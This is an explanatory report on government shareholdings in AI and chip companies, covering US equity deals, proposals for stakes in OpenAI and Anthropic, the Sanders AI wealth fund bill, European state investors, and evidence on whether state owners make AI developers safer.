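Most of the other deals involve minerals, chips or quantum computing, an experimental technology that could one day break current encryption. The table shows some of the deals listed in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The estimate of what the MP Materials holding would become comes from Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US stake in Nvidia, report says*.

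| Company | Aim | What the government provided | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chip manufacturing | $8.9 billion | 9.9% of the shares and a conditional warrant |
| US Steel | Domestic steel production | Approval of a takeover | A golden share with one director and several vetoes |
| MP Materials | Rare-earth magnets | $400 million | Convertible preferred shares and a ten-year warrant, about 15% in total if exercised |
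| Lithium Americas | Lithium | Later loan repayments | Warrants for 5% |
| Trilogy Metals | Critical minerals | $35.6 million | 10% |
| GlobalFoundries | Chip manufacturing | Commerce Department support | About 2% |

Published counts of these deals differ because some count deals and others count companies, and the government can make more than one deal with the same company. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 announced deals, including many that had not closed. About two months later, the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 41 companies in an analysis that CBS News reported on 1 December. Both counts include warrants, which may never become shares.

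Estimates of the money involved vary even more. In February 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, put it at about $10 billion, mostly for Intel. By October the Council on Foreign Relations estimated around $30 billion. Some of the increase comes from new deals, such as a $1 billion commitment to IBM for a quantum-chip factory. The totals also depend on whether researchers count loans and promised money as well as money spent on shares.

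No single fund manages all this. In 2025 Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to draw up plans for a national wealth fund, but departments have kept making their own deals. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Journal that Washington has "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer". Congress approved the bank rescues of 2008, but it hasn't approved this programme. Analysts told the newspaper that the legal authority for some of the deals is untested, which would matter a lot if the administration tried a similar deal with a company worth a trillion dollars.

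### The 5% idea

In early 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the administration that the government hold stakes in large AI companies, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Investor.bg's *Тръмп даде сигнал за интерес на правителството към собственост в АІ компании*. His idea was that several developers would donate shares to a common fund. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI.

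In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, the plan could extend to other developers and may need an act of Congress. At the valuations of the time, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion and 5% of Anthropic about $48 billion. The OpenAI stake came to roughly $125 per American, so its value would have to rise a great deal before it could provide people with a living income.

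The reports don't say whether the shares would have votes or whether the companies would issue new ones. If the companies issued new shares, they would dilute the existing shareholders, including the Gulf funds. An investor with 1% of OpenAI would end up with 0.95%. The government's 5% would still be larger than any stake a foreign state fund is known to have, but it would not give the government control, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. At Anthropic, 5% of the Class A shares would carry about 2.5% of the general votes. Anthropic's directors would also have to explain to new public shareholders why they were giving away tens of billions of dollars.

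OpenAI presents the fund as a way to share wealth with people who own no shares. Financial Express reported another aim, to ease tension with the administration after it had delayed some advanced models. But Altman reportedly raised the idea more than a year before the delays, so they can't have been his original reason. Media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that loses money when OpenAI's shares fall has a reason to protect the company.

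Trump likes the idea of government stakes in AI companies but has been vague about the details. In June he spoke of the public becoming "a partner" in the companies. When TIME asked him in an interview whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he firmly rejected nationalising the leading labs, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported. Not everyone around him supports even minority stakes. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, has warned about the risks of government ownership.

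### Shares in return for public money

A second design would copy the Intel deal. The government would give a developer public money, perhaps for data centres, in return for shares. Taxpayers would then profit if the developer did well, which normally doesn't happen with a grant.

The government has no large unpaid grants to OpenAI or Anthropic that it could convert into shares, so it would need new money to buy a stake. The same is true of a stake in Nvidia, an idea Trump raised privately in late 2026, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Buying 5% of OpenAI in newly issued shares at its autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion would cost about $66 billion, more than seven times what the government put into Intel. Because the federal government runs a deficit, it would have to borrow the money, in effect betting that AI shares will return more than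 the interest on its debt.

Developers might still want such a deal if they could no longer raise enough private money. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants but not for data centres, according to a Reuters report in CNA. A guarantee is cheaper for a government than buying shares, as long as the borrower repays. Officials could also ask for warrants in return, as they did when they let Lithium Americas defer repayment of a loan.

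Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, objects that the government would worry more about whether its investment paid off than about the public interest. This criticism applies to any design that gives the government valuable shares, though the government has more to lose if the design also costs public money.

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would give the public a half share of every large American AI business, including voting rights. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, he argued that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should own part of it and be able to slow it down.

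The bill calls the transfer a one-time tax of 50%, payable in shares. The shares must be newly issued, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum. A company with 100 shares would therefore issue another 100 to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep the same number of shares, but their percentage stakes would halve. GIC's stake in Anthropic, for example, would fall from roughly 1.4% to 0.7%.

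The tax would also apply to later share issues, so the government's stake would stay at 50%. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raises $100 billion. Normally the government and the earlier private investors would each be diluted from 50% to about 45.5%. Under the bill, the government would stay at 50%, the new investors would own 9.1%, and the earlier private investors would fall to 40.9%. This would be expensive for developers that raise money every few months, and even more expensive for their early investors.

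Companies would have to pay if they had at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. That covers far more than the leading developers. Sanders expected the fund to be worth $7 trillion, but OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth about $3.6 trillion in June, so half of their shares would provide only $1.8 trillion. Most of the rest would have to come from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business, so that the public received shares only in the AI business. Google uses AI throughout its search engine and could take longer than 90 days just to decide what to separate.

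An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. According to the summary that accompanied the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the commission would have seven members, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress and confirmed by the Senate. Besides a chair and vice chair, one member each would represent labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. No more than four members could belong to the same party. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, with no instruction on what to do when these conflict.

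The commission would vote the shares and choose representatives for each company's board. With exactly half the votes, it could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but would need at least one other shareholder to pass one. The tax covers every class of share. Read literally, it would give the fund half of each class, including the special shares that control some companies, so founders could no longer outvote it.

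The board representatives would have to pursue the commission's goals even when this hurt the company financially. Other shareholders could not sue them or any private directors who agreed with them. This would remove a director's duty to the company as one of the main obstacles to using a board seat for political ends. For example, a state-appointed director could vote to delay a profitable model because of its likely effect on jobs, and no investor could sue over it.

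The fund would pay 5% of its value each year toward direct payments, healthcare, education and housing. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which matches Sanders's estimate. The money would have to come from company dividends, because the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay the other shareholders $350 billion too. The $700 billion total is more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies paid in dividends in 2024. OpenAI still loses money, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms were not yet profitable. The $1,000 payments are therefore unlikely to start soon after the bill passes, unless Congress funds them another way.

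Sanders also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would not have spent anything on the shares, but the public would own half of the companies, so it would bear half of any fall in their value, and the payments would shrink.

Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, supports the broader idea of a public claim on AI profits. Supporters often compare it with the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. They also point out that AI developers relied heavily on data the public created. The comparison with oil is imperfect because much of the oil lay under land Alaska already owned, whereas private investors paid for the chips and the training.

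The American Action Forum expects the bill to slow innovation. It fears that companies would compete for officials' favour and that private directors would give in to government representatives to avoid retaliation. It also argues that competitors would behave alike if the government owned half of every AI company and had the same goals for each. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. However, it overstates the law in saying that common ownership is generally illegal. Investment funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The Clayton Act, an American competition law, restricts the narrower case of one person or organisation having directors at two competitors.

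Two law professors have proposed a milder version, a tax payable in stock that would not give the government a controlling stake. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University, discussed it with Reuters. The tax would collect from companies that have valuable shares but no profits.

### Anthropic's digital dividend

Anthropic has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", a payment to Americans that the government would fund by taxing the AI sector. Nobody would have to transfer shares, so officials would gain no shareholder votes and have no portfolio to protect. In a June essay, Dario Amodei wrote that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced demand for workers. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would give people investments of their own.

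Anthropic has not ruled out public ownership. The summary of the Sanders bill quotes an Anthropic document that suggests national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Still, a tax is more convenient than public ownership for a company whose founders want to keep control.

How much a tax would raise depends on what the government taxes. A tax on profits would bring in little from OpenAI for now. A tax on sales would raise money immediately, but companies could pass some of it on to customers. A capital gains tax would have reached early investors who sold after Anthropic's share price rose, but not those who kept their shares. Foreign government funds are largely exempt from American tax on such gains. Congress could change any of these taxes each year, which makes them easier to correct than a 50% shareholding but also easier for an industry to remove through lobbying.

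| Design | What the government gets | Who pays | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported suggestion | 5% of each participating developer | Existing shareholders | Voting rights unspecified |
| Intel model | Shares in proportion to funding | Taxpayers, who may profit later | Negotiable; very little at Intel |
| Sanders bill | 50% of large AI businesses | Existing shareholders | Half the votes, plus board representatives |
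| Digital dividend | Tax revenue | Companies and perhaps their customers or investors | None |

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Sanders is due to chair the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions again in January. This makes hearings on AI and jobs much more likely, but it helps the ownership bill less, because Trump can veto it and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The bill also expires with the current Congress in early January, so Sanders would have to introduce it again.

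Sanders has promised to reintroduce a different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In a Senate speech on 2 December, he called AI a national emergency and urged Congress to pass the act, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The bill would not give the government any shares, and it has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders also cited polling in which 81% of Americans said Congress was doing too little to regulate AI (The New Republic, *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*). That figure is weak support for the June bill, because people can want more regulation without wanting the government to own the companies.

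Democrats are also likely to investigate the shares the government already owns. Some had asked for documents on the mining deals before the election, and Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, expects them to focus on the equity stakes. They worry, for instance, that the government might favour companies it holds shares in when it issues permits. A stake in OpenAI or Anthropic negotiated by the White House alone would therefore face subpoenas and possibly lawsuits. As of early December, the most likely addition to the portfolio seems to be another chip or minerals company, and no AI developer has publicly agreed to terms.

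### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff that the administration had asked the company to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages. Bloomberg, Reuters and The Information all reported the request. OpenAI would start with about 20 trusted partners, according to Mint's *US grows anxious over AI*, which relays Bloomberg's account. Mint's headline says the government ordered the delay, but the report describes a request.

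The request that OpenAI stagger its release of GPT 5.6 came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, according to Financial Express' *Trump admin asks OpenAI to ‘stagger’ GPT 5.6 release*. Officials were worried about security and expected to approve customers one at a time during the preview. Altman said this was not the company's "preferred long-term model" but told staff that OpenAI had to work with the government even when it disagreed.

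The government owned no stake in OpenAI. No OpenAI shareholder is known to have obtained anything comparable, and even a large one would not normally get to approve individual customers. OpenAI probably complied to avoid an export order like the one that, earlier that month, had given Anthropic only hours to cut off foreign users from its strongest models.

Trump had also signed an executive order that month telling officials and companies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The framework would let the government review certain models for up to 30 days before release. These reviews would give Washington regular early access to new models, which is one of the main benefits a government might seek from owning shares.

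### The return of Nvidia's chief executive

Nvidia's board gave way on the choice of chief executive, a decision that normally belongs to directors alone. Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder, resigned from the post on 12 November 2026 over his relationship with a woman whom American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang has said he does not believe she was an intelligence asset. The board refused his offer to return, and its chairman, Harvey Jones, said on an earnings call that the directors did not intend to reinstate him, according to Ajker Patrika's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

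Trump then publicly urged Nvidia to take Huang back. Vice President JD Vance made the case to board members over the weekend, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in the Associated Press report *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, carried by WFTV. Officials assured the company that Huang's return posed no national security risk. On 23 November the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. Trump told CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

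Trump has a reason to exaggerate his part, and the board had its own reasons to change its mind. Nvidia's share price had fallen, and it rose more than 31% on the day Huang came back. The company said that meetings with Huang had convinced the directors that he was candid. The government's assurance may also have persuaded directors who feared a security problem that officials saw none. But the directors reversed a firm public position within days of Trump's intervention, and Nvidia needs his government's permission to export its best chips, so it is hard to believe that his wishes made no difference.

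The United States owned no shares in Nvidia. Since January 2026 it has been entitled to an estimated 15% to 20% of the proceeds from certain chip sales to China, but this is revenue sharing, not equity (Mint, 2026). Trump himself has tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, which the White House says independent managers control.

The day after Huang's return, Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. Officials have since told Semafor that he is serious, but Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* gives no details of the stake's size or structure. If the government copied the terms of the Intel deal, it would promise to vote with Nvidia's board on most matters. It would gain a financial return, but its shares would give it less say on a question like who should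 be chief executive than Trump already had in November.

### France and Mistral

European governments have much less power over the leading AI developers than the US government does. France can regulate how OpenAI sells its services in France, but it can't order an American company to keep serving French customers, and it doesn't control the supply of Nvidia's chips. This gives France a reason, which Washington would not have, to own part of a domestic developer.

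Bpifrance belongs to the French state and Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. It joined Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, when the company was a few weeks old. The round raised €105 million and valued Mistral at about €240 million. The size of Bpifrance's investment isn't public, but €10 million would have bought about 4% of the company then, before dilution, and less than 0.1% in September 2025, when Mistral was valued at €11.7 billion.

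In Mistral's 2025 funding round, the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for producing chips, supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion raised. It received about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. The other investors, including the French state's bank, Bpifrance, supplied the remaining €400 million and received about 3.4%. ASML, a private industrial partner, therefore has a clearer formal position at Mistral than Bpifrance, which has announced no veto or special rights.

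Bpifrance is supposed to make money and to help French companies grow large without leaving the country or selling themselves to a foreign buyer. In February 2025 it said it planned to put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. Its investments also support the government's wish for an AI supplier that another country can't switch off. Anthropic's shutdown of its models in June 2026 must have strengthened that wish. Bpifrance also has a role in Campus AI, a planned data-centre site near Paris that would give Mistral more computing power.

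European Union law limits how much extra Bpifrance can pay for these national benefits. If a public investor buys shares on the same terms as private investors who are investing a significant amount, the European Commission generally treats the purchase as a normal investment. If the public investor pays more or accepts worse terms, the purchase may count as state aid, which needs the Commission's approval, and a company may have to repay aid it received unlawfully. A purchase can pass this test and still have a political aim, as with the Gulf and Singaporean stakes.

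The French government has other ways to get what it wants from Mistral. It can guard against a foreign takeover by screening any non-European investor that seeks control of, or more than 25% of the votes in, a French company working on AI. It is also a customer, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the military and related public bodies use Mistral's models on infrastructure that France controls. The Bpifrance stake therefore mainly adds capital, a share of the profits and a signal to private investors that the state wants the company to succeed.

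### The United Kingdom

Britain has no state shareholding comparable to Bpifrance's stake in Mistral. Google bought DeepMind, the country's best-known AI developer, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. Much of British AI policy since then has aimed to avoid losing another such company to a foreign buyer.

In January 2025 the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford wrote for the UK government, recommended a unit to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI. By "stake" he meant influence and economic benefit as well as shares. The unit would be able to invest in companies, create new ones with private partners, and offer them computing power and access to public data. The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit later that year with up to £500 million, and chose James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, to chair it.

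The unit can use its budget for things other than shares. Its first award, of up to £8 million, went to OpenBind, a project to produce data on how drugs bind to proteins, which researchers can use to train models. In November 2025 the government also promised up to £100 million to buy chips from British AI hardware companies if their products meet an agreed performance standard. The government gets no shares under this arrangement, but the company gets a first buyer that it can show to private investors.

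Even if the unit had spent its whole £500 million on Anthropic's February 2026 round, it would have bought less than 0.2% of the company. In a young British company, a few million pounds can buy several per cent, and the government may be able to ask for something in return, such as keeping research in the country. But most companies at that stage never become important, a risk Bpifrance also took when it invested in Mistral in 2023.

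Britain's strongest legal protection, like France's, doesn't require the state to own shares. Under the National Security and Investment Act of 2021, a buyer must notify the government before acquiring more than 25% of a British company that works on certain kinds of AI. Ministers can then impose conditions or block the deal, a power they did not have when Google bought DeepMind.

Britain has mostly relied on agreements with American developers for access to the most capable models. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July, covering the use of AI in public services and, in OpenAI's case, possible investment in British data centres. The memoranda are not legally binding, and the government bought no shares in either company to get them.

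## Whether state shareholders make AI companies safer

A state shareholder could make an AI company safer by pressing it to test its models longer, secure them better or delay a risky release. To do so, it would have to want more caution than the company's other owners do and have a way to influence the company. A fund with 1% or 2% of the votes can't outvote the people who control the American developers. Those who expect states to want more caution point to their long time horizons, the harm accidents could do to the public, and some funds' shares in rival developers.

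### Long horizons

A government usually expects its country to outlast any venture fund, so it has more reason than venture investors to care about harm decades away. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024* describes the mission of Norway's fund as building wealth for future generations.

Suppose weak security at an AI company would cause a $100 billion loss 20 years from now. An investor that discounts future money at 10% a year would pay up to about $15 billion today to prevent it, while one that discounts at 3% would pay up to about $55 billion.

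A long investment horizon makes much less difference if the accident happens soon. A venture fund with a ten-year life would also lose money from a disaster in three years, and many people in the AI industry expect very powerful systems within a few years.

Not all state investors have long horizons. MGX has outside investors who will want their money back, and Chinese guidance funds often close after seven to ten years. Politicians who oversee a fund may care more about the next election or summit than about the long term. A patient shareholder can also be less demanding, because it is more likely to keep its shares through a scandal that would make others sell.

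### The public cost of accidents

A private investor can lose only what it invested. If criminals used an AI system to shut down hospitals or a power grid, a government would also pay for the emergency response and repairs, and would lose tax revenue. A government that owns shares therefore has a reason to consider costs that a venture firm can ignore.

This reason is stronger the more of the damage the country itself would suffer. Suppose MGX's Anthropic shares are worth $20 billion, and a rushed release would raise their expected value by 10%, or $2 billion, but add four percentage points to the chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage worldwide. The UAE produces roughly 0.5% of the world's output. If countries suffered in proportion to their output, its share of the damage would be $5 billion, and its expected loss 4% of that, or $200 million. Abu Dhabi would have a net expected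 gain of $1.8 billion, while other countries would bear nearly all of the $40 billion in expected damage.

These figures are invented, and they leave out deaths and political blame. Abu Dhabi also plans to run its government on AI, so a fault in a widely used model could hurt the emirate more than its size suggests. But a small country with a large shareholding can still have a financial reason to accept risks that would be bad for the world.

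A fund may also lose money from an accident through its other investments. Norway's fund is worth $2.2 trillion and owns small parts of thousands of companies. A 5% fall in its value would cost $110 billion, far more than the $40 billion value of a 1% stake in a $4 trillion technology company. This gives Norway a stronger financial reason for caution than MGX has, but a large private index fund has the same reason.

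### Shares in rival developers

An investor that owns shares in competing developers gains little when one of them beats another. Suppose two equal developers, A and B, are racing to build the next generation of models, and the winner will be worth $1.5 trillion and the loser $500 billion. An investor with 2% of each will have $40 billion whoever wins. One that put the same money into 4% of A will have $60 billion if A wins and $20 billion if B does.

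Company A can test its new model fully or skip some of the tests. If it tests fully, each company has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that halves the value of both companies, perhaps because governments respond with strict limits on the whole industry. If A skips some tests, its chance of winning rises to 60% and the chance of an accident rises to 5%.

**Expected value of each holding, in billions of dollars**

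| Holding | A tests fully | A skips tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of A and 2% of B | 39.80 | 39.00 | −0.80 |
| 4% of A | 39.80 | 42.90 | +3.10 |
| 2% of A and 1% of B | 29.85 | 30.23 | +0.38 |

The investor with equal stakes wants A to test fully, because skipping tests only makes an accident more likely. The investor who owns shares only in A wants it to skip the tests, and would still want this at any accident risk below about 19%.

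B can skip tests too. If both do, each again has an even chance of winning, and the accident risk might be 9%. Each of the two $40 billion investors could then expect $38.2 billion, less than if both companies had tested fully. An owner of A alone can't prevent this by holding A back, because B would gain from A's restraint, whereas an owner of both companies would want to hold both back.

Anthropic has described a similar problem. According to thezvi, an AI newsletter, the company makes clear in its prospectus that it won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. It also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve its own AI. A shareholder with influence over several developers might help them slow down together.

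The argument weakens quickly once the stakes are unequal. As the table shows, an investor with 2% of company A and 1% of company B gains slightly when A skips tests. MGX hasn't published the size of its stakes in the three American developers, so outsiders can't tell how much it matters to MGX which of them wins.

Speed may also make the whole industry more valuable. If skipping tests made A and B together just over 2% more valuable, say by bringing in customers sooner, even the investor with equal stakes would favour it. That investor might also favour skipping tests if the real danger was losing to a third company in which it owned nothing.

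This argument also applies to private investors, many of whom own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon has far more at stake in the two companies than any state fund is known to have. An investor that asked both developers to delay their models could also violate competition law, which restricts coordination between rivals through a go-between.

### The airline studies

Economists have long argued about whether common ownership, in which the same investors own competing companies, changes how those companies behave. Most of the argument concerns American airlines. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2014) found that ticket prices on a route rose when the airlines flying it came to share more owners. It also estimated that common ownership raised market concentration by ten times the increase that competition authorities presume likely to give companies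 more power over prices. *“Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership” at Seven Years* (Tecu, 2021) called the result potentially the first empirical evidence of such an effect.

The study's main measure combined each airline's market share on the route with how much of the competing airlines the same investors owned and controlled. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, argued that market shares, not ownership, explained the measure's link with prices.

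They tested this by replacing one part of the measure at a time with placebo data. The measure was still strongly linked to ticket prices when the ownership data were replaced, but the link disappeared when the market shares were replaced. If common owners were causing the higher prices, the results should have been the other way round.

Dennis and colleagues (2022) add two objections in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, a summary of their paper. The original study assumed that investors exert control only by voting, but shareholders can also talk to managers or threaten to sell. When Dennis and colleagues allowed for this, the link between common ownership and prices was no longer statistically significant. The original study also treated shareholders of bankrupt airlines as still having full control and a full claim on profits. In half of the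 quarters studied, at least one major airline was bankrupt, and changing this assumption weakened the link considerably.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that the placebo test was invalid. The placebo was supposed to hold market shares fixed, but it tended to fall when real market shares rose. They say this was an artifact of data that did not cover the same airlines and routes in every period. Using a placebo that separated ownership from market shares, they found that changes in ownership predicted changes in price and that their first study had underestimated the effect.

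The reply answers the placebo test better than it answers the objections about control and bankruptcy, so the airline evidence remains contested. Even if the original study is right, it is a weak guide to AI safety. It measured ticket prices, and a company that competes less might release products more slowly but also spend less on quality. Common owners would also have to influence managers through votes, pay or persuasion. Anthropic's founders control most of its votes and own much of its stock, so they have their own reasons to want it to beat OpenAI.

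The dispute could still affect state funds through regulation. Some scholars who accept the airline results want to limit an investor that owns several companies in an industry to less than 1% of that industry. For airlines, the purpose would be to lower prices. If the argument about races is right, applying the same limit to AI would push funds toward backing a single developer and give them more reason to want that developer to hurry.

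### When the owner is also the regulator

The main argument against state ownership is that a government with shares in a company may enforce safety rules less strictly. Senator Sanders's bill would give the public half of every large American AI business. According to CNA, he wants people to be able to "stop what's bad" and also to benefit from the financial gains, but stopping something bad could reduce those gains.

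The earlier example of a rushed release shows how large this conflict can get. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so its share of the losses from a $1 trillion accident would be $250 billion. If rushing raises the risk of the accident by four percentage points, the expected cost to the United States is $10 billion. If it owns no shares, it has a clear reason to stop the release. If it owned 5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a 10% rise in the share price would bring it $7.5 billion and reduce its net expected loss to $2.5 billion. It would profit from the rushed release if it owned more than about 7% of the company, and with half of the company it would gain $75 billion on its shares.

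Governments already face a version of this conflict because they tax profits. The 21% federal corporate tax gives the US Treasury a larger claim on a profitable developer's income than a 5% stake would. Shares may still influence officials more than taxes do, because their value changes every day and a president can boast about it.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied whether American regulators treat public and private polluters alike. They argue that a private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, but the manager of a public utility may have to persuade politicians to raise its prices or budget. In their view, a public body also often has less to lose by breaking a rule, because no regulator can threaten to close a city's only water supplier, and a fine just moves money within government.

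Regulators also have less reason to punish public bodies than private companies, because public bodies have political allies and tend to do better on appeal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when it resisted environmental law over its Tellico Dam, but it then obtained an exemption from Congress.

To test the theory, Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same laws. They looked at 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and at 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They controlled for differences such as size, past violations, local incomes and the state each facility was in.

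| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations by water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for a clean air violation | 1% less likely | No |
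| A fine for a clean air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the plants and hospitals had a serious clean air violation in a given year, so 20% more means one extra facility in a hundred. When Konisky and Teodoro added other kinds of facility to the clean air comparison, the gap in violations was no longer significant. Still, the evidence that public bodies break rules more often is stronger than the evidence that regulators treat them more leniently, except for the result on fines.

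Part of the theory applies poorly to AI companies. OpenAI sets its own prices and has competitors, and this would still be true if the government owned 5% of it. The facilities in the study were public bodies, while the government's possible stakes in AI developers are mostly small. The regulator's reluctance applies better, because officials who ordered a developer to withdraw a model would reduce the value of a public asset and might have to explain this to the president.

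Public ownership can also make managers more responsive to regulators. Earnhart and Jacobson's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* compares private facilities with publicly owned sewage works. It suggests that forces beyond the managers' control affect violations at public plants, but that non-financial motives may lead managers there to respond more strongly when regulators step in. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky suggested remedies besides privatisation, namely stronger incentives and more help for public bodies to comply.

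The conflict between a government's roles as owner and regulator arises mostly when it owns shares in domestic companies. Abu Dhabi doesn't regulate how OpenAI trains its models in the United States, so MGX's stake can't make American regulators more lenient. The stake could still affect how strictly the UAE regulates OpenAI's services within its borders, or whether it supports an international agreement to slow AI development.

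### State-owned companies and the environment

A larger study, *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* (Hsu, Liang and Matos, 2021), used data on government shareholdings and environmental ratings for listed companies in 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. State-owned companies had better ratings and emitted less carbon dioxide, the opposite of what critics of state ownership would expect. The result held with ratings from three different providers.

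Governments might just own companies that were already cleaner, so the researchers looked at how companies reacted to events that drew attention to environmental harm. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, state-owned companies improved their environmental record, especially utilities and companies in countries that relied more on nuclear power. They also improved after unusual heat and drought, and when their country's government moved to the left. These tests make it more likely that state ownership caused the improvement, though a government that cares about pollution can also use regulation and contracts to press the companies it owns.

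The two studies can be reconciled because they measured different things in different kinds of organizations. Konisky and Teodoro counted rule violations at American public bodies, many of them local and short of money. Hsu and colleagues used ratings of large listed companies, which can raise capital and charge market prices. A company can earn a good rating for investing in cleaner products and still break a rule about testing water.

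Hsu and colleagues also found that state ownership mattered more where environmental regulation was weak. A government that lacks good laws may still get some of what it wants by owning the company. Most countries regulate frontier AI lightly, so this finding supports state ownership of a domestic developer, such as France's stake in Mistral, more than it supports a state stake in an industry with strict inspectors.

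Hsu and colleagues found the effect for shares owned directly by the company's own government, but not for shares owned by foreign governments or sovereign wealth funds, so it did not extend to the kind of stakes that Gulf states and Singapore hold. In an article for an investors' association, Hsu, Liang and Matos explain that sovereign funds care more about financial returns, while a domestic government cares about pollution in its own country. The effect was also weaker in state-owned companies that did more business abroad.

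A factory's smoke mostly harms its neighbours, whereas a dangerous AI model could do harm anywhere, including in the Gulf. That difference could matter, but the numbers in the example of the rushed release suggest that a small country would still bear only a small part of the damage. The study's null result for foreign states is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging MGX, QIA, GIC and Temasek, even though none of the companies in it was a frontier AI developer.

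### Norway's expectations and its votes

Norway's fund is the best test of whether a state shareholder will act on AI safety, because it publishes what it expects of companies and how it votes. It owns about 1% of the largest listed technology companies, including Google's parent, Alphabet.

Norges Bank Investment Management's expectations of companies are fairly demanding. *Responsible artificial intelligence*, a 2023 statement by Nicolai Tangen, who runs the fund, and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its head of governance, holds boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. It calls for additional controls on systems that could pose particularly severe risks, along with independent checks and regular audits. It also supports comprehensive regulation, on the grounds that this would help the fund's investments as a whole, and mentions that many experts favour an international oversight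 body. *Consumer interests* (2023), which sets out the fund's formal expectations of companies, also calls for human oversight and control of AI.

Norway's wealth fund sent its views on AI to the boards of 60 of its largest companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). One of the fund's executives said a board should know whether its company was a high-risk user of AI and what the company's policy was. She thought the whole board needed to understand this and that appointing one AI expert would not be enough.

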